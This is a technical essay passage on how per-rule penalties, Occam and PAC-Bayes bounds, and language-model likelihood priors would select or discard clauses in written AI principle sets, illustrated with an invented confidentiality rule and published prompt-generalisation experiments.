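The limits on λ depend on what counts as one rule. If a test may join two conditions, the single rule *if there is no consent and no life at risk, keep quiet* is still selected up to λ = 1/4 on the original verdicts. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes methods that penalise the total number of conditions in a list instead of the number of rules. Under that penalty the one-rule and two-rule versions are penalised equally, since each contains two conditions. With the flipped verdict, the correct list loses to "always disclose" under either way of counting, because any list that gives the right answers also makes one mistake on that sample and is penalised for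 at least one rule.

### The exception that covers three cases

Angelino and colleagues prove that every rule in an optimal list must correctly classify at least a share λ of the cases. Deleting a rule from an optimal list lowers its penalty by λ and sends the cases that stopped at that rule to later lines. At worst, the list then gets all of those cases wrong, so its error rises by at most the share of cases that the deleted rule had classified correctly. If that share were smaller than λ, the shorter list would have a lower score, and the original would not be optimal.

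With λ at 0.01 and 400 cases, a rule must get at least four cases right to stay in the list. Suppose the drafters of the secrets rule have 400 verdicts, and in three of them someone's life is at risk. The exception for danger to life gets all three right, which lowers the error by 0.75 percentage points, but it adds a penalty of one point, so it drops out of the list. The proof does not account for what happens to the people in those three cases.

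A rule must classify at least four cases correctly to stay in the list, but four may not be enough, since a later line might have got some of them right anyway. In the original eight cases, the consent rule classifies four correctly and is still dropped once λ exceeds 1/8.

Collecting more verdicts would eventually restore the exception under a two-part code. Here the minimum is a share of the sample, so at λ = 0.01 the exception would fail with either 400 verdicts or four million.

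Some methods directly require each rule to cover a minimum number or share of cases, as the 10 per cent filter of Findeis and colleagues does. When refining its AI principles, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* discards any that apply to fewer than 2 per cent of the sampled comparisons, or 4 per cent in some settings. Clifford and colleagues first try each candidate on 20 or 50 comparisons, because useful principles that seldom apply need more evidence. *Falling Trees* (2026) describes a learner that penalises only branching, so a plain list of any length would incur no penalty. To rule out endless lists, the learner also has a maximum depth and a minimum number of cases at each end point. Such a minimum does little damage when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, but it would delete the exception for danger to life.

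### Weighting cases by gravity

The obvious fix is again to count each grave case more than once. In a sample of 400, giving each of the three life-and-death cases a weight of two raises their share to 6 out of 403, or 1.5 per cent, which is enough to keep the exception.

Software can weight individual cases. *Fast Optimization of Weighted Sparse Decision Trees* (Behrouz and Rudin, 2022) reports that earlier algorithms for finding provably optimal small trees could not handle weighted cases, because they rely on the error changing in fixed steps. One of the paper's solutions converts the weights to whole numbers and copies each case that many times. Angelino and colleagues say that their program could weight yes-verdicts and no-verdicts differently, although they did not pursue this. That would be too coarse for secrets, because the pregnancy announcement and the overdose both have the verdict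 "tell", and a heavier weight on that verdict would raise both.

Angelino and colleagues also warn that their lists are not suitable for making policy, in part because the score leaves out the consequences of true and false positives. Weights can account for these. Suppose each of the three overdoses has a weight of ten, and the assistant can check only whether the conversation mentions pills. That test covers the three overdoses and 20 harmless conversations, in which the assistant would now betray a confidence. The rule *if the conversation mentions pills, tell a parent* corrects errors with a weight of 30 and creates errors with a weight of 20, so the learner keeps it. It would still keep the rule with 25 betrayed confidences, but drop it at 26. That may be the right trade, since saving three children's lives can justify a good deal of embarrassment. But the drafters, not the learner,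 decided this when they chose a weight of ten. With a weight of two, the learner would have dropped the rule.

A large weight also magnifies mistakes. In this sample, a single case with a weight of five makes up more than 1 per cent of the total, so it can justify a rule of its own if some test picks it out. If a reviewer misread that case, the drafters would repeat the mistake of the police rule, this time on a matter of life and death. So grave cases need more reviewers than ordinary ones.

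Weighting does nothing for a catastrophe that the sample does not contain, because there is no case to weight. Drafters who foresee one can add an invented case to the sample, or write the exception at the top of the list themselves and exempt it from the penalty. Either way, they rely on their own judgement that the exception is needed, and the penalty helps only with the ordinary rules below it.

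### Reversing, withholding and narrowing

The word "unless" covers three different things that a drafter can do to a rule:

- An exception can reverse the answer: *if someone's life is at risk, tell.*
- An exception can withhold an answer: *if the police are asking, this rule does not settle the matter.* Another principle or a human being then has to decide.
- The drafter can state the rule more narrowly from the start: *keep secrets that put nobody's life at risk.* This is silent about dangerous secrets and needs no exception for them.

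Rivest's lists can express reversals because each line gives a yes or a no, but no line can withhold an answer. The principles of Clifford and colleagues can return "not applicable", which leaves the comparison to other principles. This works as long as another principle applies.

A scoring rule must also specify how much a withheld answer counts. If it counts as a mistake, a rule that withholds never classifies anything correctly, so by the theorem of Angelino and colleagues it cannot appear in an optimal list for any λ above zero. Counting it as half a mistake is still too harsh, because if a list is wrong more than half the time on some group of cases, the drafter can reverse its answer there and be wrong less than half the time. Withholding therefore improves the score only if it counts as less than half a mistake, and only for cases where the panel is seriously divided.

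Legal philosophers disagree about whether narrowing a rule differs from making an exception to it. Finkelstein (2000), in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, starts from criminal law, where a legislature can write "and not in self-defence" into the definition of murder or create a separate defence that applies to many crimes. On her account, Ronald Dworkin held that an accurate statement of a rule includes all its exceptions, which leaves only rules of varying completeness. Frederick Schauer held that a judge who adds an exception while deciding a case has changed the rule. Joseph Raz thought that rules have weight, so one valid rule can outweigh another. A majority vote over principles is a crude version of this idea. Finkelstein argues against Dworkin and Schauer that some conditions properly stay outside the rule they qualify. On a sign that reads "Do not enter unless authorized personnel",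 the "unless" clause is part of the rule, while a doctor who goes in to help someone having a heart attack is an exception to it.

Real exceptions of this kind would be hard to put in a list. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* discusses legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's claim that one cannot state every exception to a legal rule. Hart thought that a rule ending in an open "unless" is still a rule, but it would be unusable as a line in a decision list because the executor could not tell when the test was met.

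Schauer would have judges depart from a rule only when following it gives an absurd or preposterous result, so his threshold depends on how bad a single outcome is. Keeping quiet about the overdose meets that standard, which would allow the exception. But under the per-rule penalty λ, the exception fails because it covers only three cases in 400.

The choice between reversing and narrowing makes a practical difference when facts are missing. Take the two lists that fit the original eight verdicts:

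- If there is consent, disclose. If a life is at risk, disclose. Otherwise, keep quiet.
- If there is no consent and no life at risk, keep quiet. Otherwise, disclose.

The two lists agree on every combination of the three facts. Suppose, though, that the assistant cannot tell whether the girl with the painkillers is joking. If a test fails unless the assistant can establish that it holds, the assistant keeps her secret under the two-rule list and tells her father under the one-rule list. Criminal law has a similar problem with self-defence. The prosecution must prove every element of an offence, but a state may require the defendant to prove a separate defence. Finkelstein objects that legislatures can undermine the presumption of innocence by turning elements into defences. A penalty per rule favours the one-rule list whenever a single test may combine two conditions. The drafters would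 then have an assistant that discloses secrets when in doubt, although the panel never judged a doubtful case.

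## What Occam bounds prove about short rules

Rivest's formula for the number of verdicts a learner needs gives the same number for a list of two lines as for a list of forty. An Occam bound, a theorem of the same family, does distinguish them. It limits how far a rule's error on new cases can exceed its error on the sample, and the limit is tighter for rules with shorter codewords.

### One rule, written in advance

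Start with a single principle set that the drafters wrote before seeing any verdicts. Its sample error is the share of the m sampled verdicts that it gets wrong. Its true error is the share it would get wrong in the long run, on new cases from the same source. If the cases are independent draws, each one is like the toss of a coin that lands on "wrong" with a probability equal to the true error. The sample error is then unlikely to fall far below the true error, and a concentration inequality puts a number on "unlikely":

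chance that the sample error is more than t below the true error ≤ e^(−2mt²)

The drafters choose an acceptable chance of failure, δ, set the right-hand side equal to it, and solve for t, which gives t = √(ln(1/δ) / 2m). With 400 cases and δ = 0.05, t is about 0.06. If the set gets 12 per cent of the sample wrong, the drafters can put its true error at no more than about 18 per cent. This procedure gives a bound that is too low at most one time in 20.

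### Many rules, one of them chosen for its score

Drafters usually compare many principle sets and keep the one that scores best, which favours lucky sets. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no verdicts and a thousand rules that each answer at random. Each rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so it is more likely than not that at least one will. Its perfect score would be no evidence that it will do well on new cases.

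The remedy is to divide δ among the possible principle sets. Before seeing any cases, the drafters give each set c a share P(c), and the shares add up to at most one. They then apply the inequality to each set with δ × P(c) in place of δ, so the limit for a set with a smaller share is allowed a smaller chance of failing. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that the limit fails for at least one set is at most δ times the sum of the shares, which is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the limit therefore holds for every set at once, including whichever one the drafters pick after looking at the scores.

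Any prefix code supplies suitable shares, because the values 2^(−L) add up to at most one. For a set of L bits, ln(1/P(c)) is L ln 2, and the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every set,

true error ≤ sample error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

The square root is the allowance for luck, and it is larger for longer sets.

This derivation follows Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005), which puts "prior" in quotation marks when describing the shares because they need not express anyone's beliefs. They only divide up a fixed total. Rivest's formula is the special case in which every list gets the same share, so the formula doesn't depend on a list's length.

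In Langford's running example, a forecaster always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If those days were not used to choose the forecaster, an approximate calculation with δ = 0.1 puts its true error between 0.26 and 0.50. If they were used, and the forecaster had a prior weight of 0.1, the range widens to 0.22–0.54.

The idea goes back to *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, 1987), which showed that any fast method of finding a nearly shortest rule consistent with the observations is also a method of learning from examples, in a precise sense defined by Leslie Valiant. The result required the rule to fit every observation. Sakakibara's *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples* points out how strongly the early work depended on examples without errors. Langford's version doesn't require a perfect fit, which matters because some verdicts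 will be mistakes.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the theorem from a single rule to a probability distribution over rules. The drafters fix the shares P as before, look at the cases, and then choose any distribution Q. The limit applies to an executor that draws a rule from Q afresh for each case. The relative entropy of Q from P, which measures how far Q is from the original shares, replaces ln(1/P(c)).

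For example, suppose a rule about missing money needs a threshold, and the code offers 1,024 equally likely amounts, so naming one takes ten bits. If 256 of those amounts do about equally well on the sample, the drafters can spread Q evenly over them, which reduces the penalty for the threshold to two bits. If Q puts all its probability on one rule, the penalty is again ln(1/P(c)), and the PAC-Bayes bound is the Occam bound with a small extra term. Researchers have used both kinds of bound on real prompts, with a language model supplying the prior probabilities.

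### Limits for sets A and B

Set A is 60 bits long and has a sample error of 12 per cent. Set B is 260 bits long and has a sample error of 4 per cent. With δ = 0.05, the limits on their true errors are as follows.

| Cases | Set A: sample error + allowance | Set B: sample error + allowance | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.36 | 0.04 + 0.48 = 0.52 | A |
| 3,700 | 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | about equal |
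| 10,000 | 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17 | 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14 | B |

With 400 cases, the limit for B is useless, because tossing a coin would get yes-or-no verdicts wrong only half the time. A drafter who chose the set with the lower limit would choose A up to about 3,700 cases and B beyond that. Under the two-part code, she would switch at about 700 cases.

The two methods penalize length differently. In the two-part code, B's 200 extra bits are a fixed total, so doubling the number of cases halves the penalty per case. In the Occam bound, the length and the number of cases are both under a square root, so halving the allowance takes four times as many cases. At 700 cases, B's sample error is eight points lower than A's but its allowance is 18 points larger, so A still has the lower bound.

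Much of the delay comes from the convenience of the formula. The square-root form treats every error rate as if it were close to one half, where luck plays the largest part. Langford also gives a sharper form, which limits the relative entropy between the sample error q and the true error p:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

Solving this for p gives limits of 0.32 for A and 0.46 for B at 400 cases, and 0.15 and 0.09 at 10,000. The order now changes near 1,450 cases. The remaining difference arises because the two-part code compares how briefly each set describes the verdicts already collected, while the Occam bound compares the highest true error each set could have unless the sample was very unusual. The bound allows more for luck when a set is longer, so it needs more cases before it favors the longer set.

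Fresh verdicts help the drafters far more than brevity does. Suppose they collect another 400 verdicts that they didn't use to write either set, test both sets on them, and split δ equally between the two. If the error rates stay the same, the limits are 0.19 for A and 0.11 for B, regardless of the length of either set. Langford's first practical recommendation is to report limits from fresh cases, but the drafters cannot then use those cases for writing. He compared the two approaches on standard data sets, holding out a fifth of the data for the test-based limit and using all of it for the Occam bound. The Occam bound was sometimes better on the smaller data sets.

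### What a short code does not show

A rule with a higher error limit can still make fewer errors on new cases. The drafters of the secrets rule had 100 cases. The bare rule has 15 bits and a sample error of 22 per cent, which gives a limit of 48 per cent. The rule with exceptions for danger to life and for public secrets has 45 bits and a sample error of 9 per cent, which gives a limit of 50 per cent. A drafter who minimised the limit would keep the bare rule. But on 100 new cases the bare rule got 23 wrong, compared with 11 for the rule with exceptions.

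Langford proves that no one can improve the bound in general, because for any rule lengths and sample size, some learning problem nearly reaches it. But he builds that problem from rules whose mistakes are independent given the right answer. Principle sets that share most of their clauses make mostly the same mistakes, so there are fewer separate chances for a bad set to score well by luck, and the bound is too pessimistic for them.

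The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* that the theorem's proof relies on short strings being scarce, not on simplicity as such. Searching only rules with short descriptions means searching a small set, and any other set as small would do. His example starts from a numbered list of every possible rule. Given n cases, it keeps only the rules numbered m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than n. For 400 cases that leaves 78 rules, most of them extremely long, since the last one's number has more digits than anyone could write out. If one of the 78 fits all 400 cases, the drafters can be 95 per cent confident that its true error is below 2 per cent.

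The same trick works for principle sets. Before looking at any case, the drafters could give the codeword 0 to Anthropic's 84-page constitution and put a 1 in front of every other codeword. The constitution is then one bit long, and with 400 cases its allowance is seven points. Set A grows from 60 bits to 61, which raises its limit by about a fifth of a point. Without a short codeword assigned in advance, any set longer than about 1,150 bits has an allowance of more than 100 points at that sample size, so the bound guarantees nothing about it.

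In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), Herrmann turned this into a formal objection to the 1987 result. He proved a parallel theorem that, by the same reasoning, would justify preferring complex hypotheses, and concluded that restricting the space of hypotheses is what makes learning possible. Keinath-Esmail and Louis replied in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025). Shalizi sympathises with much of their reply but rejects their complaint that Herrmann's "anti-Occam" methods are ill-defined. He thinks that both these methods and the original Occam methods depend on how one chooses to represent the rules.

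Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, suggests that short codes and plain rules often go together partly because measures of simplicity usually make complex objects more numerous than simple ones, so a class that admits more complicated rules will normally be larger. But the link can break. He cites the family of sine curves, which has one adjustable number but can reproduce any labelling of a suitable set of points, however many there are. A principle set that reads *Do what is reasonable* would be in the same position if the drafters could adjust the executor's idea of "reasonable" until it matched the verdicts. The bound applies to a text together with its executor, and both have to be fixed in advance.

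Sterkenburg nevertheless defends a preference for simplicity. He argues that anyone who wants guarantees that sample error is a good guide to true error has to give up some fit for simplicity, where simplicity is a property of the class of candidate rules. He says explicitly that this does not assume the truth is simple. The guarantees are also relative to the candidates, so a drafter may find nearly the best of the short principle sets even when none of them is any good. This would probably show up in the sample error.

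The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simplicity distinguishes believing a simpler theory from adopting it as a working theory. An Occam bound, like an MDL score, can justify adopting a short set of principles but not believing it. Shalizi makes the related point that a statistician can sometimes predict better with a model she knows is false.

The 95 per cent describes how reliable the procedure is before anyone draws the sample, so the table does not show a 95 per cent chance that A's true error is below 0.36. Sterkenburg notes that a conclusion about one particular set takes an additional step, such as the argument that either the limit holds or something exceptional has happened.

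The guarantee also fails if the drafters choose the code after seeing the cases. The secrets rule with eleven exceptions got all 100 sampled cases right. If the drafters now give it a one-bit codeword, the formula gives a limit of 14 per cent on its error rate, but the rule got 19 of the 100 new cases wrong. Under the code they fixed beforehand, the rule has at least 190 bits and its limit is 82 per cent. The drafters can still choose a *rule* after seeing the cases, because the limit holds for all rules at once.

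### The conditions for moral use

An Occam bound can show that a short principle set is probably close to morally correct only if the cases are independent draws from the population that matters, the verdicts are morally correct, and the drafters fix the code used to measure length before they see the cases. Hard cases that the drafters hand-picked fail all three conditions.

Langford calls independence the only assumption in his framework that nobody can verify. He admits that it doesn't quite hold even for the weather, although widely separated days come close. Drafters who collect hard cases tend to write variations on a few stories, changing a teenager's age or the number of pills. If 400 cases consist of 40 stories in ten versions each, and a principle set always gets either every version of a story right or every version wrong, there are only 40 independent draws. The limit for set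 A is then 0.87 instead of 0.36.

Hard cases are also unrepresentative, because drafters pick them for the conflicts between principles. A rule's error rate on them is therefore a poor guide to its error rate in ordinary conversations. A rule that requires telling a parent whenever a conversation mentions pills would look faultless if tested only on overdoses.

Drawing cases at random from real conversations would solve this problem, but the sample would contain few hard cases. If one conversation in 1,000 is a hard case, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten, and Set B could get every one of them wrong while staying within its limit of 14 per cent. The drafters could instead draw at random from the hard cases alone, but they would first need a way to recognise hard cases that doesn't depend on which ones occurred to them. Even with a proper random sample, the limit applies only to the population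 sampled, and people may bring different problems to the assistant next year.

The second condition is that the verdicts are correct. "True error" in the theorem means disagreement with further verdicts from the same source, so to limit moral error the drafters have to add the share of verdicts that are themselves wrong. At 10,000 cases, B's moral error is at most 14 per cent plus that share. For ordinary cases the share may be small. But people choose hard cases largely because reviewers disagree about them. If a question has a right answer and reviewers split 60 to 40 on it, at least 40 per cent of the individual verdicts are wrong. Adding 40 points to B's limit raises it to 54 per cent, which is too high to be useful. Recording only the majority's verdict might help, but only if majorities are usually right about such questions, and the theorem doesn't show that they are.

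Drafters usually revise the code's vocabulary because of hard cases. They add "missing money" to the list of situations because of the treasurer, then score the rule on a sample that includes him. They may use any experience when they fix the code, provided that the sample is new. This is difficult to arrange for famous dilemmas, which every drafter has already met and formed a view about. The condition on the code is still the easiest of the three to repair, because drafters can freeze the vocabulary and then collect new cases.

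### Errors that more data does not remove

Collecting more verdicts shrinks the bound's allowance for chance but does not reduce the other sources of error. In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) derive PAC-Bayes bounds for language models that receive their task through a prompt. The terms due to limited samples go to zero as the data grow, but two other terms do not.

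One kind of error comes from the limited capacity of the prompt. In one example, a patient's pain varies continuously, but she reports it as a whole number from 1 to 10. All the severities that share a number look identical to the model, so its best guess is the middle of the range. That guess will be somewhat wrong for nearly everyone, however many patients the model has seen. A short principle set may have the same defect if it sorts situations into groups that are too coarse.

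The other comes from a misspecified goal. Suppose a clinician wants the model to state the probability that a patient needs urgent care, but a safety policy caps the probability the model may report at 50 per cent. If the patient's real probability is 90 per cent, the best permitted answer is 50 per cent, even with unlimited data and perfect training. Mguni and colleagues prove that whenever the ideal answer lies outside the permitted set by at least some fixed margin in a non-negligible share of cases, the average error cannot fall below a positive floor. This is nearly true by definition, but a separate term for the floor is useful because a bound on sampling error does not include it.

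Their ideal is whatever the user wants, and users can want bad things. If the user were a poisoner, refusing to help would also count towards the floor. To apply the argument to morality, we have to replace the user's wishes with the correct answers. The misspecified goal is then agreement with the reviewers.

In the town where people think a wife should have no secrets from her husband, the rule *Tell a husband whatever his wife confides* is 25 bits long in the invented code. Suppose it matches every verdict the drafters collect about such secrets. The limit on its true error is then 16 per cent with 400 verdicts, 3 per cent with 10,000 and 0.3 per cent with a million. Collecting more verdicts doesn't change how many wives the assistant wrongs in each hundred conversations.

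## Penalising instructions that a language model finds improbable

An Occam bound needs a code that the drafters fix before they see any cases. The invented code for secrets covers only 1,024 situations, so nobody could write a constitution in it. A language model supplies a code for any text because it gives a probability to every possible next word. Some researchers have used these probabilities to penalise written instructions, with a larger penalty for less probable wording.

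### From next-word probabilities to a penalty

A language model reads a text one token at a time. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear gives the probability of the whole text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that product, which is also a sum over the tokens:

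penalty = −log P(first token) − log P(second token, given the first) − log P(third token, given the first two) − …

Logarithms to base 2 give the penalty in bits. *Priced Guidance* (2026) uses the same sum as the compressed length of a text, and the marker that ends the text adds to that length.

Here are two versions of the secrets rule with invented probabilities, treating each word as one token and leaving out the end marker.

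| Text | Words | Bits for each word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Keep secrets unless someone's life is in danger* | 8 | 8, 6, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 27 |
| *Keep secrets unless treasurers steal* | 5 | 8, 6, 5, 15, 4 | 38 |

The shorter rule has the larger penalty. After "unless someone's life", a reader can almost guess the rest, so those words add little. Hardly anyone would guess "treasurers", which adds 15 bits because the model gives it a probability of about 1 in 33,000. Adding words never lowers the total, since no probability is greater than one, but a long run of predictable words can add less to the penalty than one surprising word.

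Researchers often report a text's perplexity instead, which is the average penalty per token with the logarithm undone. An average does not penalise length. *Keep secrets* alone averages seven bits a word and the eight-word rule averages 3.4, although the rule's total is nearly twice as large. The bounds below use the total.

### Descriptions that sort pictures

In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) applied this penalty to study why prompts chosen by trial and error generalise well. People often try many wordings on the same examples and keep whichever works best. The winning prompt usually does nearly as well on new examples, even though choosing it this way ought to overfit.

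The test case was CLIP, a system that converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers and measures how close a picture is to a text. To sort pictures of animals, a researcher writes one description per class, such as "This is a dog" and "This is a cat", and CLIP assigns each picture to the closest description. The researcher changes only the descriptions, not CLIP itself.

The researchers wrote a search program that imitates an overeager prompt engineer. It extends the descriptions one token at a time, tries all 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary, and keeps the one that sorts the most training pictures correctly. They then had LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, compute the penalty for all the descriptions together, and put it into a PAC-Bayes bound for n training pictures:

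test error ≤ training error + √((penalty + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

The table gives some of their results. The "equal tokens" column shows the limit when every token in the vocabulary is equally probable, so only length matters.

| Picture set | Training error | Test error | Limit, equal tokens | Limit, LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, searched descriptions | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.128 | 0.063 |
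| CIFAR-100, searched descriptions | 0.142 | 0.180 | 0.471 | 0.266 |
| OfficeHome, searched descriptions | 0.070 | 0.115 | 0.601 | 0.260 |
| ImageNet, handwritten descriptions | 0.243 | 0.256 | 0.448 | 0.319 |

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the bound came within about six percentage points of the test error. The best earlier bound that Akinwande and colleagues cite for a neural network on ImageNet was 0.409, and it used part of the data to choose the prior. Their formula and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images imply a penalty of about 15 natural-log units per description, compared with about 108 if every token were treated as equally likely.

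The search also did not overfit to mistaken labels. When the researchers scrambled some of the training labels, accuracy fell on both the training and test pictures, so the program had not found wordings that reproduced the errors. But the descriptions were at most ten tokens long, and a long principle set has far more room to encode a reviewer's mistake.

The limits on test error are looser when there is little data. With 20 pictures per class from CIFAR-10, the searched descriptions had a test error of 0.138 and a limit of 0.634. The equal-token limit was 1.675, which rules out nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1, so the language model's prior still helped.

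Adding the penalty to the search tightened the limits on CIFAR-10 at a similar accuracy, but did not make the descriptions much more coherent. A separate run restricted to English words described the ten CIFAR-10 classes with words such as "ornithophile", "froggery" and "horsemonger", and got only 3.3 per cent of new pictures wrong. These findings matter for written guidance because they show that a text can steer a model well without telling a human reader much about what the model will do.

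Akinwande and colleagues also acknowledge that their bounds are valid only if CLIP was not trained on the same images, and its makers have not disclosed its training data. The bounds do not explain why CLIP classifies images well in the first place. They show only that choosing among descriptions for such a model adds little overfitting.

### One question about hate speech

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, applied the method to a task closer to judging behaviour, deciding whether online comments in the public ETHOS data set contain hate speech. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the executor and aimed for a useful limit from a few hundred examples, far fewer than Akinwande and colleagues used for their tightest limits.

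Their main change was to the prior. A language model's probabilities depend on the text that comes before, so they placed an introductory text in front of the instruction and did not charge for it. They tried three versions:

- no text at all, as in the earlier work;
- a short handwritten note saying that the task is to find classification labels for hate speech detection;
- a text that a program had optimised so that prompts from an earlier successful run became more probable.

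An automatic method then revised the instruction over 200 steps, using a language model to learn from each version's mistakes. Most runs optimised for a lower limit, but one optimised only for accuracy. Each limit holds with 90 per cent confidence. Because the method tests promising prompts on more examples than others, Madras and colleagues also recalculated every limit as if each prompt had been tested on 160 examples.

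| Instruction | Introductory text | Penalty | Training error | Test error | Limit | Limit at 160 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Does this input contain hate speech?* (handwritten) | none | 39.6 | 0.200 | 0.145 | 1.977 | 0.818 |
| The same | note on the task | 26.9 | 0.175 | 0.145 | 1.497 | 0.644 |
| A 30-word definition (optimised for accuracy) | note on the task | 83.3 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 1.630 | 0.953 |
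| *Is this message hateful or discriminatory?* (optimised for the limit) | none | 44.5 | 0.133 | 0.149 | 0.882 | 0.734 |
| *Is this hate speech?* (optimised for the limit) | note on the task | 17.4 | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| *Does this statement contain hate speech? (Yes/No)* (optimised for the limit) | optimised text | 28.9 | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.695 | 0.587 |

Under the 30-word definition, a statement is hate speech if it expresses hatred or prejudice towards a specific group, based on characteristics such as race or religion, with the intent to cause harm or marginalise. This definition had the lowest training error, 0.087, but its test error was 0.141. The shorter prompt *Is this hate speech?* had a higher training error, 0.131, but a lower test error, 0.112. A penalty should produce this pattern if the long definition had overfitted.

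The evidence that the penalty helps is weak, however. The 95 per cent confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap, and Madras and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions. The same handwritten question had a training error of 20 per cent in one run and 17.5 per cent in another, a difference almost as large as the 2.9 points between the two optimised instructions on the test. Showing that the penalty helped would take a much larger test set and more than one task.

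The limit of 0.468 is also about four times the instruction's actual error. For a yes-or-no question, it guarantees accuracy only slightly better than a coin toss. The researchers say the limit may be too high to be useful, but they count any limit below 0.5 from so few examples as progress.

### What the prior rewards

The handwritten question has the same six words in the first two rows of the table, but its penalty falls from 39.6 to 26.9 when the note precedes it. The note has already mentioned hate speech, which makes that phrase in the question easier to predict. The test error stays at 0.145. Madras and colleagues do not state the unit of the penalty. If it is bits, the note made the question about 6,000 times as probable, and if it is natural-log units, about 300,000 times.

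The penalty can grow more slowly than an instruction's length. The 30-word definition is more than seven times as long as *Is this hate speech?*, but its penalty is less than five times as large, at about 2.8 units per word against 4.4 for the short question. This is because earlier words can make later ones easier to predict, such as "ethnicity" in a list that already includes race and religion.

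There is some evidence that familiar wording also works better. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, compared many phrasings of the same instruction. When OPT 175B sorted news articles by topic, the prompt *What is this piece of news regarding?* gave 40.9 per cent accuracy and *What is the most accurate label for this news article?* gave 71.2. Across all the phrasings for that task, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77, so wordings that were more predictable to the model tended to do much better. On film reviews, by contrast, the less predictable wordings gave the right answer a higher probability.

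Later results cast some doubt on the rule of thumb that language models respond best to low-perplexity prompts, and *The language of prompting* (2023) calls on researchers to revisit it. Low perplexity also doesn't guarantee that text is meaningful. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a passage made of repetitions and another with very simple vocabulary had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unusual place had the highest.

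The free introductory text is also a loophole. Drafters could put Anthropic's entire constitution there, followed by a request to repeat it. A capable model would then assign high probability to almost every word of the copy, so the penalty for an 84-page document would be close to zero. This is equivalent to giving the constitution a one-bit codeword in advance, and it is just as legitimate, provided that nobody has looked at the cases. Madras and colleagues allow the introductory text to depend on some of the cases, but then only the remaining cases count as evidence in their theorem.

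### Conventional wording and moral content

For principle sets, a language-model prior has one advantage over the invented code. It draws on a great deal of human experience about which exceptions are sensible, before the drafters have collected any verdicts. With 100 verdicts, the two-part code dropped the exception for danger to life, because the clause took 15 bits and saved 14.8. Under the invented probabilities above, *unless someone's life is in danger* takes only 13 bits, so the drafters would keep it. People have written that exception into so many confidentiality rules that a language model gives it a relatively high probability. The clause about the tennis club would still take more bits than it saves.

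But the discount depends on how often people write something, whether or not it is right. Suppose a language model has learned mostly from the writings of the town where people believe a wife should have no secrets from her husband. It would find *Tell a husband whatever his wife confides* easy to predict and *Let a wife decide what her husband knows* surprising. The reformer's rule would therefore start with a larger penalty, which more verdicts from the same town would not correct.

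Real language models learn from far more than one town, but a moral view that few people hold yet, or that people have only just begun to put into words, will still receive a large penalty. In the past, some such views were right before they became popular.

The hate speech prompts also differ in how they handle a disputed question, whether hate speech requires an intention to harm or marginalise people. The 30-word definition requires that intention, so it excludes a slur that someone repeats as a joke, meaning no harm. *Is this hate speech?* leaves the question to Gemini. This prompt gets a low penalty because "hate speech" is a common phrase, and it works because the model has learned how people use that phrase, but a drafter can't tell from the prompt whether the joke counts.

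Penalising improbable instructions may help where the model's understanding is better than the drafters' definition, and the lower test error hints that it might have been. It works badly where the drafters want the model to depart from what it would do anyway, because the instructions that change a model's behaviour most are often the ones it finds least probable. Suppose the drafters conclude that the assistant should not tell a father about his 17-year-old daughter's pregnancy even if he asks directly. *Act in the young person's best interests* is conventional and incurs a small penalty, but it leaves the decision to the executor. A sentence that states their conclusion is longer and less predictable, so it has to correct enough verdicts to offset a larger penalty.

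Long documents still incur a large penalty under any such prior. Claude's constitution has over 35,000 tokens. If a language model needed two bits per token, the penalty would be about 70,000 bits, and the Occam bound would require some 2.4 million verdicts to bring the allowance for luck down to ten percentage points. Giving every token equal probability, with a vocabulary the size of CLIP's, would make the penalty nearly eight times larger. Even with the language model, a document of that length would need too many verdicts for the guarantee to be practical.

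### How far anyone has tried it on principles

Nobody appears to have published a trial of this penalty on a constitution or any other set of moral principles. The closest experiment, by Madras and colleagues, used one yes-or-no question, one data set and one executor. Its "error" means disagreement with the labels in ETHOS, so the experiment can show whether an instruction that the language model finds probable predicts human verdicts, but not whether the instruction is morally correct.

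Clifford and colleagues do not penalise improbable wording when they choose their AI principles. Under a majority vote, their first batch of principles reproduced 69.5 per cent of the training preferences but only 60.7 per cent of the held-out ones, and a likelihood penalty might plausibly narrow that gap. In one comparison, two language models produced quite different lists from the same conversations, one concerned with relationships and understanding, the other with practical matters such as cash flow. The lists reproduced 65.7 and 66.0 per cent of held-out preferences. But a likelihood penalty would choose between them mostly by how familiar their sentences sounded, which seems a poor guide to which list better describes what people value.

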